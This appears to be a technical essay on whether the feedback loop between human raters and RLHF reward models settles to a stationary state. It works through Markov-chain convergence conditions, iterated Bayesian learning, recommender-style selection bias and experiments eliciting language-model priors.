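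Even then, the difference wouldn't show how much of the change the loop caused, since tastes also change for other reasons. Carroll and colleagues define influence as a departure from the course that preferences would have taken if the AI had done nothing. Suppose the share of raters who prefer long replies would have risen from 40% to 60% anyway, and with the AI it rose to 80%. The raters have drifted 40 points from the start, but the AI caused only 20 of those. It is hard to say what "nothing" means for annotators whose job is to read AI outputs. A control group that rates an older model's outputs is a rough substitute, because the older model may be influencing them as well.

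### The harm in holding preferences still

But zero drift may not be the right target. Tomašev and colleagues worry about AI assistants that stick too closely to a record of their users' past values. In their simulations, such assistants slow people's adjustment to changing circumstances. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences change people in ways they can't foresee, and Tomašev and colleagues draw on her work to suggest that anchoring people to their current values may keep them from having such experiences. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew would have people give weight to the values of their past, present and expected future selves. That would permit some change, but Carroll and colleagues point out that someone who reset the weights at every decision could end up with inconsistent plans.

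Societies also change preferences on purpose and often approve of it. Kanwal and Tran give moral education and public-health work on smoking as examples, and propose judging how preferences change rather than how far they are from a fixed target. On this view, a change is acceptable if, among other things, the person endorses it on reflection, it has a sound basis in knowledge, and it didn't result from manipulation.

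This fits the cases of Bob and Diana better than any measure of distance does, but it is hard to apply. Asking raters whether they approve of how their tastes have changed isn't enough, because Bob, once converted, approves wholeheartedly. One rater may have come to like long replies because she found uses for the extra detail, and another because she has read nothing else for months. They would give the same ratings and might both approve of the change, so a developer could tell them apart only with a record of how each rater's tastes changed.

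## The Markov-chain argument for convergence, premise by premise

To predict whether the loop settles, nobody needs to know why a rater's tastes changed. It is enough to know how likely the loop is to move from each state to each other state in one round. If those probabilities depend only on the present state, the loop is a Markov chain, and a standard theorem gives conditions under which such a chain settles. Applied to reward models and raters, the premises are:

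1. The state contains everything that matters for the next round.
2. The update rule is the same in every round.
3. The loop can get from every state to every other, in one round or several.
4. The loop does not cycle with a fixed period.
5. The number of possible states is finite, or the loop returns to its states often enough.

It follows that the loop has exactly one stationary distribution, and that the probabilities of its states approach that distribution from any start.

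The first premise is memorylessness, which means that once the present state is known, earlier history doesn't help predict the next one. How plausible this is depends on what the state includes. It has to include the policy as well as the reward model and the raters, because the policy's replies can affect the fitted scores, as Munos and colleagues showed. It also has to include any old ratings that developers reuse. It is less clear that a state could include everything relevant about human raters.

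### Published relatives of the argument

Nobody seems to have published this argument for reward models and raters, so the version above is a reconstruction from the standard theorem, which is covered in textbooks such as Levin and Peres's *Markov Chains and Mixing Times*. The closest published argument is in *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI* (Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022), which models a system that sends outputs to many users, each with a private state. Users react at random, with probabilities that depend on the output, and the system later retrains on their combined reactions. If the loop can get from every state to every other, it has a stationary distribution. If it can also do so in the same number of rounds for every pair of states, that distribution is unique and the loop approaches it from any start.

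Zhou and colleagues make nearly the same argument as the one above, but about users instead of raters, and they apply it to credit. They simulated a lender that refits its scoring rule every year from 2002 to 2020 on the repayments of 1,000 households, and the default rates of three racial groups fell towards a similar level. The households' incomes came from census figures, and their chance of repaying a loan depended only on income, so the simulation doesn't test what happens when the system changes the people. The researchers want convergence because they think it fair that a borrower's long-run treatment should not depend on where she started, whereas a rater might well want her original preferences to count.

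In an older model, people label items for a learning algorithm. Nasraoui and Shafto (2016), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle*, treat the algorithm's successive hypotheses as a Markov chain, because the current hypothesis affects which items people see next, and their labels then produce the next hypothesis. The chain captures feedback through the data but has no variable for changes in what people prefer.

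### A loop with two states

The theorem is easiest to follow in the earlier example of raters who all share one taste, here with short and long swapped. The raters prefer short replies in state A and long replies in state B.

| Taste now | Chance of A next round | Chance of B next round |
|---|---|---|
| A (short) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B (long) | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The stationary distribution is again 75–25, now with the 75% on A. The loop approaches it because the two rows overlap. Whatever the present taste, the chance of A next round is at least 0.3 and the chance of B at least 0.1, so the rows share 0.4 of their probability, split 75–25 between A and B.

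One round is therefore equivalent to redrawing the raters' taste at random with probability 0.4 and leaving it unchanged otherwise. A redraw gives A with probability 0.75. If the raters start with A, the probability that they end the round with A is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 = 0.9, as in the table. If they start with B, it is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3.

Once the raters draw a fresh taste, their original one no longer has any effect. The chance that they go five rounds without a fresh draw is 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8%. If they start at B, the chance that they are at A after five rounds is 92% of 75%, or about 0.69. If they start at A, it is about 0.77. The difference between these two probabilities starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.6 every round.

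### The overlap argument in general

The gap in that example is a total variation distance. Roberts and Rosenthal (2004), in *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms*, define this as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It also equals 1 minus the probability that the two distributions share. The rows of the table share 0.4, so their distance is 0.6.

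Suppose that in some larger loop the next-round distributions from any two states overlap by at least an amount d (not the Cohen's d of the psychology experiments). Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2020) explain how this forces convergence in *The Coupling/Minorization/Drift Approach to Markov Chain Convergence Rates*. They imagine two copies of the same chain, one starting in any state and the other in a state drawn at random from the stationary distribution.

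While the copies are in different states, a coin toss decides how they move, with probability d of heads. On heads, both move to the same new state, drawn from the part that their distributions share. On tails, each moves according to the rest of its own probabilities. Seen on its own, each copy still follows the original rule exactly. Once they are in the same state, they move together for good, so the chance that they are still apart after n rounds is at most (1 − d)ⁿ. The total variation distance between their distributions can't be larger than that chance:

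distance from the stationary distribution after n rounds ≤ (1 − d)ⁿ

This also shows there can be only one stationary distribution. If there were two, a round would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged, which is impossible. According to *On improved convergence conditions and bounds for Markov chains* (2020), Markov introduced this overlap condition for finite chains.

Many loops have no overlap after a single round. In Jiang and colleagues' example, a rabbit hops at random between nine bushes in a square, and from opposite corners it can't reach the same bush in one hop. Over two hops the overlap is a third, and applying the bound to pairs of hops shows that the rabbit's distribution is within 0.01 of the stationary one after 24 hops. The bound is cautious, though. If the rabbit starts in the middle, the chance of finding it there is within 0.01 of its final value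 after 6 hops.

With many raters, the bound can be much looser than that. Suppose 20 annotators, about the number who produced most of Anthropic's comparisons, each switch independently with the probabilities in the table. If they all start at A in one copy of the loop and all at B in another, the next-round distributions overlap by only about 0.2%, and the bound guarantees only that the distance halves about every 400 rounds. But each annotator still has a 40% chance of a fresh draw in every round, so after 15 rounds the chance that any of the 20 has not yet had one is below 1%.

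The premises about reachability and cycling ensure that some overlap appears eventually. For a chain with N states that converges at all, *Doeblin Curves* (2026) puts the limit on how long this takes at N² rounds, which is four rounds for two states. A reward model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so the premise of finitely many states is true of the model but gives no useful limit on how long convergence takes.

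### Traps

If the table is changed so that raters at A never leave, while those at B still have a 30% chance of switching, the loop can no longer get from A to B, which breaks the third premise. The loop still settles, because the raters end up at A from either start. *Ergodic Markov Chains* (Gundersen, 2019) gives the weaker condition that a finite chain must meet in order to settle. The chain must not cycle, and it must have only one recurrent class, meaning a group of states that it moves around in forever once it has entered.

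A loop with a single trap therefore converges to that trap. The raters are locked into short replies in the everyday sense, but no early accident selected that outcome. Accidents can matter only if the loop has at least two traps. Suppose the loop also has a state in which the raters are undecided, that they are equally likely to move from there to A or B, and that they never leave either. Half of the loops that start undecided end at A and half at B. The loop has many stationary distributions, because any mixture of the two endings stays unchanged. The earlier loop in which the policy follows the majority also has two traps, unanimity for long replies and unanimity for short ones.

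Whether a real loop has traps depends partly on how strictly one defines a trap. Under the penalty formula given earlier, the best policy never gives zero probability to a reply that the starting policy could write, so raters always have some chance of seeing long replies again. But with a penalty as weak as Anthropic's, that chance can be so small that the loop would behave as if trapped for as long as anyone ran it.

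### Cycles

If the raters switch between A and B every round, each state is reachable from the other and a stationary distribution exists, with 50% on each. But a loop that starts at A is always at A after an even number of rounds and at B after an odd number, so its probability distribution never gets closer to 50–50. The share of rounds spent in each state does approach 50%.

Moves between individual states don't have to be certain for this to happen. Nikolov's *Random Walks and Markov Chains* gives an example with four states in two pairs. The chain always moves from one pair to the other, so the starting pair and the number of rounds determine which pair it is in. Developers could easily create a cycle by scheduling raters. If every fourth batch of comparisons goes to specialists instead of general annotators, the state has to include the position in the schedule, and the probabilities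 may repeat every four rounds without settling on one distribution. This is fairly harmless, since developers can compare each specialist batch with the previous specialist batch.

People's tastes are unlikely to cycle exactly. If the two-state raters kept their taste in 5% of rounds, the distance from a 50–50 split would shrink by a tenth every round. Similarly, random variation in which replies people compare would probably break the endless cycle that arose earlier from refitting the reward model on new comparisons alone.

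### Changing rules

Developers break the second premise more openly than the others. They bring in new base models and rewrite annotator instructions, and each change can alter the switching probabilities. Suppose they alternate every ten rounds between two sets of instructions, one that produces the table above and one that swaps its numbers and so favours long replies. The chance of A then swings between about 75% and 25% for as long as they keep alternating.

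The effect of the starting taste still fades, because each round has an overlap of 0.4 under either set of instructions. Two loops that start differently but go through the same changes soon have nearly the same probabilities, even though they keep moving. Mathematicians call this weak ergodicity. Strong ergodicity means that the probabilities approach one fixed distribution. *Doeblin Curves* notes that people traditionally distinguish them only when the rule can change, and proves that they are equivalent when it doesn't.

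*Iterated Piecewise-Stationary Random Functions* (2019) covers systems whose rule changes at intervals. Each rule has its own stationary distribution, and the system moves toward each one in turn, with an error that depends partly on how far apart the distributions are. In the example, ten rounds remove more than 99% of the distance to each new distribution. A loop that moved more slowly, or whose rules changed more often, would still be well short of one distribution when the next rule took effect.

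Even weak ergodicity can fail if the overlap shrinks too quickly. In the lottery version of the two-state loop, if the chance of a fresh draw is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, there is a 29% chance that the raters never draw a fresh taste. The mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin found an exact condition for weak ergodicity, which *Occupancy distributions in Markov chains via Doeblin's ergodicity coefficient* (2010) proves from first principles. Roughly, the overlaps must sum to infinity. A loop in which each new batch of ratings counts for less than the last might not meet this condition.

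### Loops with unlimited states

When the number of states is unlimited, the loop must be certain to return to each state, and the average wait must also be finite. Suppose the length that raters prefer goes up or down by one word each round with equal probability, except that it can't fall below one word. Any previously preferred length will come up again, but the average wait is infinite, so there is no stationary distribution and the probability spreads out over longer and longer replies.

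If a developer always adds new comparisons to the old ones, the system can never return to a state with fewer of them, so there is no stationary distribution over complete states. The reward model may still settle, but where it settles can depend on chance. For example, a store might start with one rating in favour of long replies and one in favour of short ones. Each new rating favours long replies with a probability equal to their share of the store, because raters have come to like what the policy writes. In this version of Pólya's urn, the share settles in every run, since each new rating counts for less as the store grows, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%.

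If the store begins with 500 ratings on each side, the final share will most likely be within about 3 points of 50%. A large stock of reference data reduces the effect of chance early ratings on this loop, but it also largely determines the final share in advance. Zhou and colleagues describe a related danger in control engineering, where a controller that acts on the running total of past errors can stop the system it controls from converging.

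The overlap argument can also fail for a loop that settles. Suppose the share of raters who prefer long replies moves halfway towards 100% in some rounds and halfway towards 0% in others, with equal chances. Two such loops that start at 20% and 90% and make the same moves are 35 points apart after one round, 17.5 after two and less than a tenth of a point after ten. But their distributions never overlap, so the total variation distance between them stays at 1. *Hoeffding's Inequality for Markov Chains under Generalized Concentrability Condition* (2023) calls the kind of convergence that uniform overlap produces a rather strict requirement, and gives simple systems in which the overlap condition fails.

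In *humancompatible.interconnect*, Nazarov, Quinn and colleagues (2025) use a condition that fits this case better. They combine the states of every part of the loop, including the people, into one Markov chain that draws each move from a list, where each possible move has its own probability. The chain has a unique stationary distribution if any two states get closer by at least a constant factor, averaged over those moves. In the example the factor is 0.5. Their software estimates the factor by simulation, which is practical for a model of a loop but doesn't check every pair of states. Somebody must also supply the rule by which people respond, and nobody has measured that rule for raters.

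### How many rounds it takes

The theorem does not bound how long convergence takes. In the two-state loop, the distance from the stationary distribution is multiplied at each step by 1 minus the sum of the two switching probabilities, provided that sum is below 1. All three loops below have the same 75–25 stationary distribution.

| A to B | B to A | Factor per round | Rounds to halve the distance | Rounds from B until the chance of A is within 1 point of 75% |
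|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 17 | 106 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 173 | 1,078 |

At one round a week, the slowest loop takes more than three years to halve its distance from its limit and about 21 years to come within a point of it.

Developers appear to run far fewer rounds than that. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, call repeated retraining a common way to stop policies from exploiting a reward model's flaws, but published counts of rounds are rare. Meta collected 14 batches of comparisons for Llama 2. After that many rounds, the fastest loop in the table would have lost more than 99.9% of its initial distance and the slowest only about 5%. The stationary distribution would therefore predict the raters' preferences well in the fastest loop, but their starting taste would be a much better predictor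 in the slowest.

A developer couldn't tell which case applies just by watching the loop. If raters went 14 rounds without changing their taste, the usual 95% confidence interval for their chance of switching would run from zero to about 19% per round. That range includes loops that settle within a few dozen rounds and loops that never move. Testing individual raters repeatedly would give more information, because each rater would provide a separate, though not fully independent, series.

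Developers could also force the loop to converge quickly by restarting it at random. If each round carried a 5% chance that they replaced all the annotators and rebuilt both models from reference data, the next-round distributions from any two states would share at least 0.05 of their probability. The distance would then halve at least every 14 rounds, largely because of the restarts.

### Markov Chain from Human Feedback

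One recent method has a name that suggests it answers the question directly. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, propose Markov Chain from Human Feedback, a way of choosing a model's outputs from people's comparisons without reducing them to a single score per reply. It starts from a reference model, such as a language model before any training on ratings, and a number U(x, y) that is larger the more people prefer reply y to reply x. Given the present reply x, the method draws the next one with probability

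P(x, y) = μ(y) × exp(U(x, y)) / Z(x)

where μ(y) is the reference model's probability of writing y, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The next reply tends to be one that people prefer to the present one. The method repeats this step, and the stationary distribution of the replies is the finished model.

The three groups of raters, who together prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by two to one, illustrate this. Let U(x, y) be the share of raters who prefer y to x, minus a half, and let the reference model write all three replies equally often. If the current reply is B, the weights are exp(1/6) for A, exp(0) for B and exp(−1/6) for C, so the next reply is A with probability 39%, B with 33% and C with 28%. The same pattern holds from A and C, so the stationary distribution gives each reply a third. The distribution of replies settles there, whereas refitting a reward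 model on the latest comparisons cycled through the three replies forever.

Koriyama and Liang prove that it always settles as long as U is bounded. Each step multiplies the total variation distance between any two distributions by at most

c = min(1 − exp(−2s), s)

which is always below 1. Here s measures how far U is from being a sum of one number for x and one for y. It is the largest error that remains after choosing those numbers as well as possible. In the three-reply example s is 1/6, so the distance shrinks at least sixfold per step. If raters fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and U is the difference between two scores, s is zero and the chain arrives in one step at the policy that RLHF would produce, because the present reply then has no influence on the next.

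All the premises hold here by design. The next reply depends only on the present one, U never changes, and every reply the reference model can write has some chance of coming next, including the present one, which rules out cycles. None of this carries over to a loop between a reward model and its raters. The states in Koriyama and Liang's chain are replies, not tastes or reward models. U is fixed before the chain starts, so nobody rates anything while it runs, and nobody's preferences respond to its output.

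If raters read the replies and changed their minds, U would change at every step. Each step would still bring any two distributions of replies closer together, but the distribution they were approaching would move. Koriyama and Liang also show that a small change in U produces a small change in the stationary distribution, so that distribution would move slowly if tastes changed slowly. Whether it ever stopped moving would depend on how U responds to the replies, which their model does not specify.

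## What the loop settles to if raters and model learn from each other

Predicting where a loop settles requires a rule for how people respond to the outputs they read. Research on how languages change offers one, which linguists and psychologists call iterated learning. In this model, each person in a chain forms a hypothesis from what the previous person produced, then produces something for the next person to learn from. For example, a child learns a language from her parents' sentences, and her own children later learn it from hers.

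Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, derived where such a chain settles if the learners follow Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence. Each learner begins with a prior, P(h), the probability she gives each hypothesis h before she sees any data. After seeing data d, she has a posterior, P(h | d), proportional to P(d | h) × P(h), so a hypothesis gains probability if it makes the data likely. Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of the prior as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a hypothesis. It need not be inborn, and may reflect experience in other areas or a limited memory.

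If all learners share a prior and each samples a hypothesis from her posterior, the chain's stationary distribution is the prior. Whatever the first learner believed, the probability that a much later learner holds a given hypothesis is close to its prior probability.

### A chain with two hypotheses

Let hypothesis A be that short replies are better, and hypothesis B that long replies are better. Every learner has a prior probability of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Each learner sees the previous learner choose once between a short and a long reply. A learner who holds A picks the short reply with probability 0.9, and one who holds B picks it with probability 0.1.

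If the previous learner picks the short reply, the probability of A rises to 0.72/0.74, or 0.973. If he picks the long one, it falls to 0.08/0.26, or 0.308. The chance that the next learner adopts A is therefore

from A: 0.9 × 0.973 + 0.1 × 0.308 = 0.906

from B: 0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308 = 0.374

This is a two-state Markov chain that leaves A with probability 0.094 and leaves B with probability 0.374. Its stationary probability of A is 0.374/(0.374 + 0.094) = 0.8, the same as the prior. The gap between a chain that starts at A and one that starts at B is multiplied by 0.53 each round and is almost gone after ten rounds.

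Showing each learner more of the previous learner's choices leaves the limit at 0.8, but the chain approaches it much more slowly because each learner is more likely to end up with the previous learner's hypothesis. With five choices per learner, the gap to the limit takes about 17 rounds to halve instead of one. With 20 choices, it takes about 65,000 rounds.

Reward models train on far more than 20 comparisons, so a loop like this would in practice keep its first hypothesis indefinitely. The loop changes faster if the hypotheses are close together. Suppose learners estimate the share of cases in which a short reply is better, and their prior has the weight of ten comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons per round, the estimate's expected distance from the prior halves about every 70 rounds, which is still far more than the 14 batches Meta collected for Llama 2.

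### Why the limit is the prior

The proof is short. Suppose that in some round the probabilities of the hypotheses already equal the prior. The probability of seeing data d is then P(d), the sum of P(d | h) × P(h) over all hypotheses, and the probability that the next learner adopts h is

Σ P(h | d) × P(d) = Σ P(d | h) × P(h) = P(h)

where both sums run over all possible data. The first step is Bayes' rule. The second holds because the probabilities of all possible data under one hypothesis add up to 1. One more round therefore leaves the prior unchanged.

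Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling. It draws from the joint distribution of two quantities by alternately redrawing each one given the current value of the other. In the chain of learners, the two quantities are the data d and the hypothesis h. Producing data redraws d given h, and learning redraws h given d. Griffiths and Kalish also explain the result informally, saying that the first learner's data are a single piece of information, whereas the prior affects every round.

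This result holds only if the general theorem about Markov chains applies. It would not apply if people who held A always picked short replies and people who held B always picked long ones, because each learner would then adopt her predecessor's hypothesis and the first hypothesis would last forever.

With one learner per round, the probability that the learner holds a given preference converges to the prior. Griffiths and Kalish extend the result to a very large population in which everybody learns from a randomly chosen member. In that case, the share of people who hold the preference converges to the prior, so in the example 80% of the population would end up preferring short replies and the other 20% would still disagree.

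### From languages to ratings

A round of RLHF can be described in the same terms. Raters have a hypothesis about which replies are good, and their choices are the data for the reward model. The reward model's scores are also a hypothesis, and the outputs of the policy trained on them are data for the raters. If the result carried over, the raters' original preferences would stop mattering, and their tastes would end up reflecting what they easily learn to like rather than what they would endorse on reflection. Raters who easily pick up a taste for confident prose would probably end up with one, even if they preferred cautious prose at first.

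But this translation is strained. Each learner in the chain is new, whereas raters come back remembering earlier rounds. The proof also needs every learner to have the same prior, and there is no reason why a reward model, whose prior comes from its architecture and earlier training, should share its raters' prior.

If the raters in the example keep their prior of 0.8 for A and alternate with a model whose prior for A is 0.01, the chain still settles, but the raters hold A only 39% of the time and the model 3.5% of the time. The raters move 41 percentage points from their prior and the model less than three, because it takes far more evidence to change the model's hypothesis than theirs.

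Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, in *When extremists win*, found the same imbalance in simulations. Their learners saw ten sentences, some of which followed a grammatical rule, and produced ten for the next learner. Half had a weak prior and expected 67% of sentences to follow the rule, while half had a strong prior and expected 9%. The average expectation was 38%, but the chain settled at 27% of sentences following the rule. Learners with the weak prior followed it 36% of the time, and those with the strong prior 17.5%. In another simulation, 95% of learners had no bias and 5% had a very strong one in favour of the rule. The whole population followed the rule almost 80% of the time. If raters and reward models resemble these learners, whichever side is harder to persuade will largely determine the outcome, and a few stubborn annotators could influence it more than a large, open-minded majority.

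The derivation also assumes that learners know how the data came about. Navarro and colleagues illustrate what happens when they don't with a jury of 12 who record their votes on a shared notepad, where each juror can read the imprint of the previous vote. All the jurors have seen the same trial and think it 60% likely that the plaintiff should win, but each treats the previous vote as independent evidence that is right 90% of the time. By the twelfth juror, the chance of a vote for the plaintiff has risen to about 67%, which is also where a longer chain would settle. The jurors count the trial evidence twice, once directly and once through the previous juror's vote, and they tend to vote as a block. A rater who treats a policy's outputs as independent evidence of good writing makes the same mistake, because those outputs partly reflect her and her colleagues' ratings.

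Raters also learn from outside the loop, by reading books, talking to people and finding out whether a chatbot's recipe works. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, changed one assumption of the original model so that the events learners see in the world can favour some languages over others. The chain then converges approximately to the average posterior that people would form from those events, so the limit depends on the world as well as the prior.

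They tested this with people who learned made-up words for 36 squares of different sizes and shades. Each person's answers became the next person's lesson, in chains of 20 people. The words came to mark size when the squares fell into a small group and a large group, and shade when they fell into a dark group and a light group. Each condition had only two chains, but all of them gave the expected result.

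Outside experience can also strongly affect the two-hypothesis chain. If every learner also sees one choice from outside the chain, which favours long replies nine times in ten, the stationary probability of A falls from 80% to about 43%. Reference data have a similar effect on a reward model.

### Learners that pick the most probable hypothesis

Training a reward model finds the scores that make the raters' choices most probable, rather than drawing scores at random from a posterior. Griffiths and Kalish note that one can interpret training a neural network this way as picking the single most probable hypothesis. Under this kind of training, the limit of the loop is no longer the prior.

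In the example, a learner who sees a short pick now always adopts A, whose posterior is 0.973, and one who sees a long pick always adopts B, because A's posterior is only 0.308. Each learner's hypothesis is therefore determined by the last choice, which matches her predecessor's hypothesis 90% of the time, and the stationary distribution is 50–50. The same is true for any prior on A between 0.1 and 0.9. Above 0.9, a single long pick isn't enough evidence to outweigh the prior, so every later learner adopts A.

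The preference for A returns, exaggerated, if some of the data are uninformative. Suppose that half the time the choice is between replies on which A and B agree. In those cases the learner chooses the hypothesis with the higher prior, and A's stationary probability is 92%, whether its prior was 0.51 or 0.89. Learners who sample would still end at their prior in both cases.

Griffiths and Kalish found similar distortions in a simulation with 260 possible languages. Four of these were compositional, meaning that parts of a word stood for parts of its meaning. When the prior gave these four a combined probability of one half, learners who sampled spoke one of them about half the time, however much data they saw. Learners who picked the most probable language always spoke a compositional one after hearing a single utterance, but other languages began to appear when they had more data. For learners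 of this kind, then, the number of comparisons and the noise in them affect both where the loop settles and how fast it gets there.

A reward model is less extreme than the two-hypothesis example because its scores can represent a divided vote. But under a weak penalty, the policy still exaggerates slight preferences, and raters learn from the policy's outputs.

### When the algorithm chooses what people see

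So far, which items the learners judge has not depended on their hypotheses. In a recommender system it does, because the system selects the items it expects people to like. RLHF does something similar when it shows raters the highest-scoring of 16 replies. Nasraoui and Shafto added this selection to iterated learning. In their version, the probability that a person sees item x next is

p(x | h) = (1 − ε) × p_seen(x | h) + ε × q(x)

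where h is the algorithm's present hypothesis about what the person likes, p_seen favours items that h predicts she will like, and q picks items without regard to h. The number ε is the share of items that escape the filter.

They claim that the chain converges to a mixture of the prior and the bias from filtering. Their equation for the limit is

p = ε × p + (1 − ε) × T

where p is the distribution over hypotheses and T is what one round of filtered learning turns it into. The equation does not support the claim. Subtracting ε × p from both sides and dividing by 1 − ε leaves p = T, from which ε has disappeared. The limit would then be the same with 1% random items as with 99%. If the p on the right stood for the prior instead, the equation would describe learners who forget everything and start again whenever they meet a random item. But a random item doesn't erase anything, because in this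 model its label still depends on the present hypothesis.

The actual limit is the stationary distribution of the chain obtained by averaging the transition probabilities of the filtered and unfiltered chains, with weights 1 − ε and ε. Suppose hypothesis A is now that a listener likes jazz and B that she doesn't, with the same prior of 0.8 for A. She likes a jazz track with probability 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B, and a pop track with probability 0.5 under either. The filter plays the track she is more likely to like under the current hypothesis, which is jazz under A and pop under B.

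| Share of random items | Stationary probability of A |
|---|---|
| All | 80% |
| Half | 85% |
| None | 90% |

Filtering favours A because a system that holds B never plays jazz, the only track that could confirm B. It plays pop instead, which is uninformative, so each round returns it to the prior. A system that holds A keeps playing jazz, and the results mostly confirm A.

Nasraoui and Shafto are therefore right that filtering shifts the limit away from the prior, although their equation doesn't show by how much. The shift also depends on the learner failing to account for the filter. The proof that the prior is stationary holds for any way of producing data, including a selective one, as long as learners use the correct probabilities. If half the tracks were random and the system took into account how it had chosen each one, the limit would be 80% again. Reward models are usually fitted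 without accounting for selection, because the Bradley–Terry formula covers only the choice between two replies, not how those replies came to be shown.

A simpler problem with selection is that ratings can show that someone dislikes an item the filter predicted she would like, but not that she would have liked one it never showed her. Nasraoui and Shafto define the human blind spot as the items that a person has at most some small chance of seeing. The algorithm's blind spot contains the items for which it has at most a small chance of getting a label. The two can differ because people often see an item and don't rate it. Whether they rate it may depend on what they think of it. For example, disappointed customers may be more likely to complain than satisfied ones are to praise. In a chatbot with a thumbs-up button, a mediocre reply could easily be visible to every user and still be in the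 reward model's blind spot.

The size of the blind spot varies greatly. Sun, Nasraoui and Shafto (2020), in *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction*, simulated a filter and counted the relevant items that it rated less than 50% likely to be relevant. These made up 4% of the relevant items in one test and 75% in another, which used real ratings.

Active learning, which selects the items whose ratings a system predicts least confidently, has roughly the opposite bias. It tends to leave out items whose ratings the system can already predict, including the ones people like most. This would give developers informative comparisons, but the raters would be learning from an unusual selection of outputs too.

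### Chains of people and of language models

Psychologists also use this result in reverse, running chains of learners to measure their priors. In *Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks*, Bravo-Hermsdorff (2023) had more than 1,200 people guess the hidden links in small networks, such as friendships in a class or trails in a park. Each person's guesses became the evidence for the next person. The inferred priors favoured sparse networks, and in the social ones people tended to expect two friends of the same person to know each other. She points out that the number of rounds a chain needs to settle depends on the task and on the prior, which is unknown before the experiment. She therefore fitted one prior to all the pairs of evidence and response instead of waiting for the chain to settle, although this too assumes that everyone shares the same prior.

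Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-4, running 100 chains of 12 rounds for each task. In one task, they gave GPT-4 the results of ten coin flips and asked it to predict the number of heads in another 100. They then simulated ten new flips at the predicted rate for the next prompt. Most chains ended near 0% or 100% heads, as chains of people had done in earlier research. Zhu and Griffiths took this to be GPT-4's prior. Each round changed only the prompt, not the model's weights. They acknowledged that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners when training does change their weights.

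Their interpretation requires GPT-4 to sample from a posterior. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, showed that a model with no prior could produce the same pattern. Suppose the model always repeats the share it has just seen, so after seven heads in ten flips it predicts 70 in 100. The next ten flips will contain seven heads on average, but chance can move the count up or down each round. Once the count reaches zero or ten, it stays there. A chain that starts at seven heads ends at all heads in 70% of runs and at all tails in the rest. Anyone who mistook this result for a prior would conclude that the model expects a coin to land the same way every time.

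Cui and Yu proposed starting the chains from different points, since chains that reach the prior should end in the same distribution wherever they start. On the coin task, GPT-4o-mini's results depended on the starting point, much as they would if it were simply copying. Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B reached the same distribution from every start, and it was not concentrated at the extremes. When the task was to predict a man's lifespan from his current age, the starting point stopped mattering for all six models tested. These models are old, but the results show that the same model can behave like a sampler on one question and a copier on another.

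GPT-4o ended near 100% heads from every start, but only because it avoided predicting zero heads, which removed one of the two traps. Chains can therefore reach the same end point from different starts even when that end point can't reasonably be called a prior.

Raters and a reward model could also copy each other. If each side matched the share of short replies it had last seen, with 1,000 comparisons per round, the expected share would stay at its starting value. But in any one loop, the actual share would drift randomly until everyone preferred the same length. Starting from an even split, this would take about 1,400 rounds on average.

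## What memorylessness requires and whether a fuller description restores it

In that copying loop, each side responds only to the last share it saw. Real raters remember earlier rounds, which looks like a fatal objection to the Markov-chain argument, because its first premise is memorylessness. But the premise is easy to misread. Let Xₜ be the state of the loop at the start of round t. The loop is memoryless if, for every possible next state s and every possible history,

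P(Xₜ₊₁ = s | Xₜ, Xₜ₋₁, …, X₀) = P(Xₜ₊₁ = s | Xₜ)

Memorylessness means that, given the current state, earlier rounds add nothing to the prediction of the next state. Whether this holds depends on what the state includes, not on how much raters remember. Suppose a rater once caught the model inventing a citation and has marked down confident replies ever since. The property can still hold if the state includes that experience. Even if raters forgot everything overnight, the property would fail if developers retrained on comparisons from the round before last and the state left those comparisons out.

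The starting point can still matter in a memoryless loop. The earlier loop in which the policy follows the majority is memoryless, yet chance in the first batch can decide how it ends.

The standard reply to the objection that humans remember is therefore to enlarge the state until it includes whatever was missing.

### A rater who reacts to the last two outputs

Suppose a rater sees one reply per round, either short or long. She tires of repetition, and the policy immediately supplies whichever style she now wants. If the last two replies were long, the next is long with probability 25%. If both were short, the probability is 75%, and if there was one of each, it is 50%.

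The last reply alone is not an adequate state. After a long reply, the chance of another is either 25% or 50%, depending on the reply before it. But the last two replies, taken in order, are enough:

| Last two replies | If the next is long | Chance | If the next is short | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| long, long | long, long | 25% | long, short | 75% |
| short, long | long, long | 50% | long, short | 50% |
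| long, short | short, long | 50% | short, short | 50% |
| short, short | short, long | 75% | short, short | 25% |

Each round, the newer reply becomes the older one, and the next reply becomes the newer one. The next pair's probabilities now depend only on the present pair, so the pairs form a Markov chain. Its stationary distribution gives 20% to each pair of identical replies and 30% to each mixed pair. From any two starting pairs, the distributions two rounds later overlap by at least half, so by the earlier bound the distance from the stationary distribution at least halves every two rounds.

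The same method works for a rater who reacts to the last k outputs. The states are then strings of k outputs, as Gallesco, Gallo and Takahashi (2025) note in *Uniqueness of stationary compatible probability measures for chains of infinite order*. If there are finitely many possible outputs, a stationary distribution exists, and it is unique if the chain has only one group of strings that it can enter and never leave.

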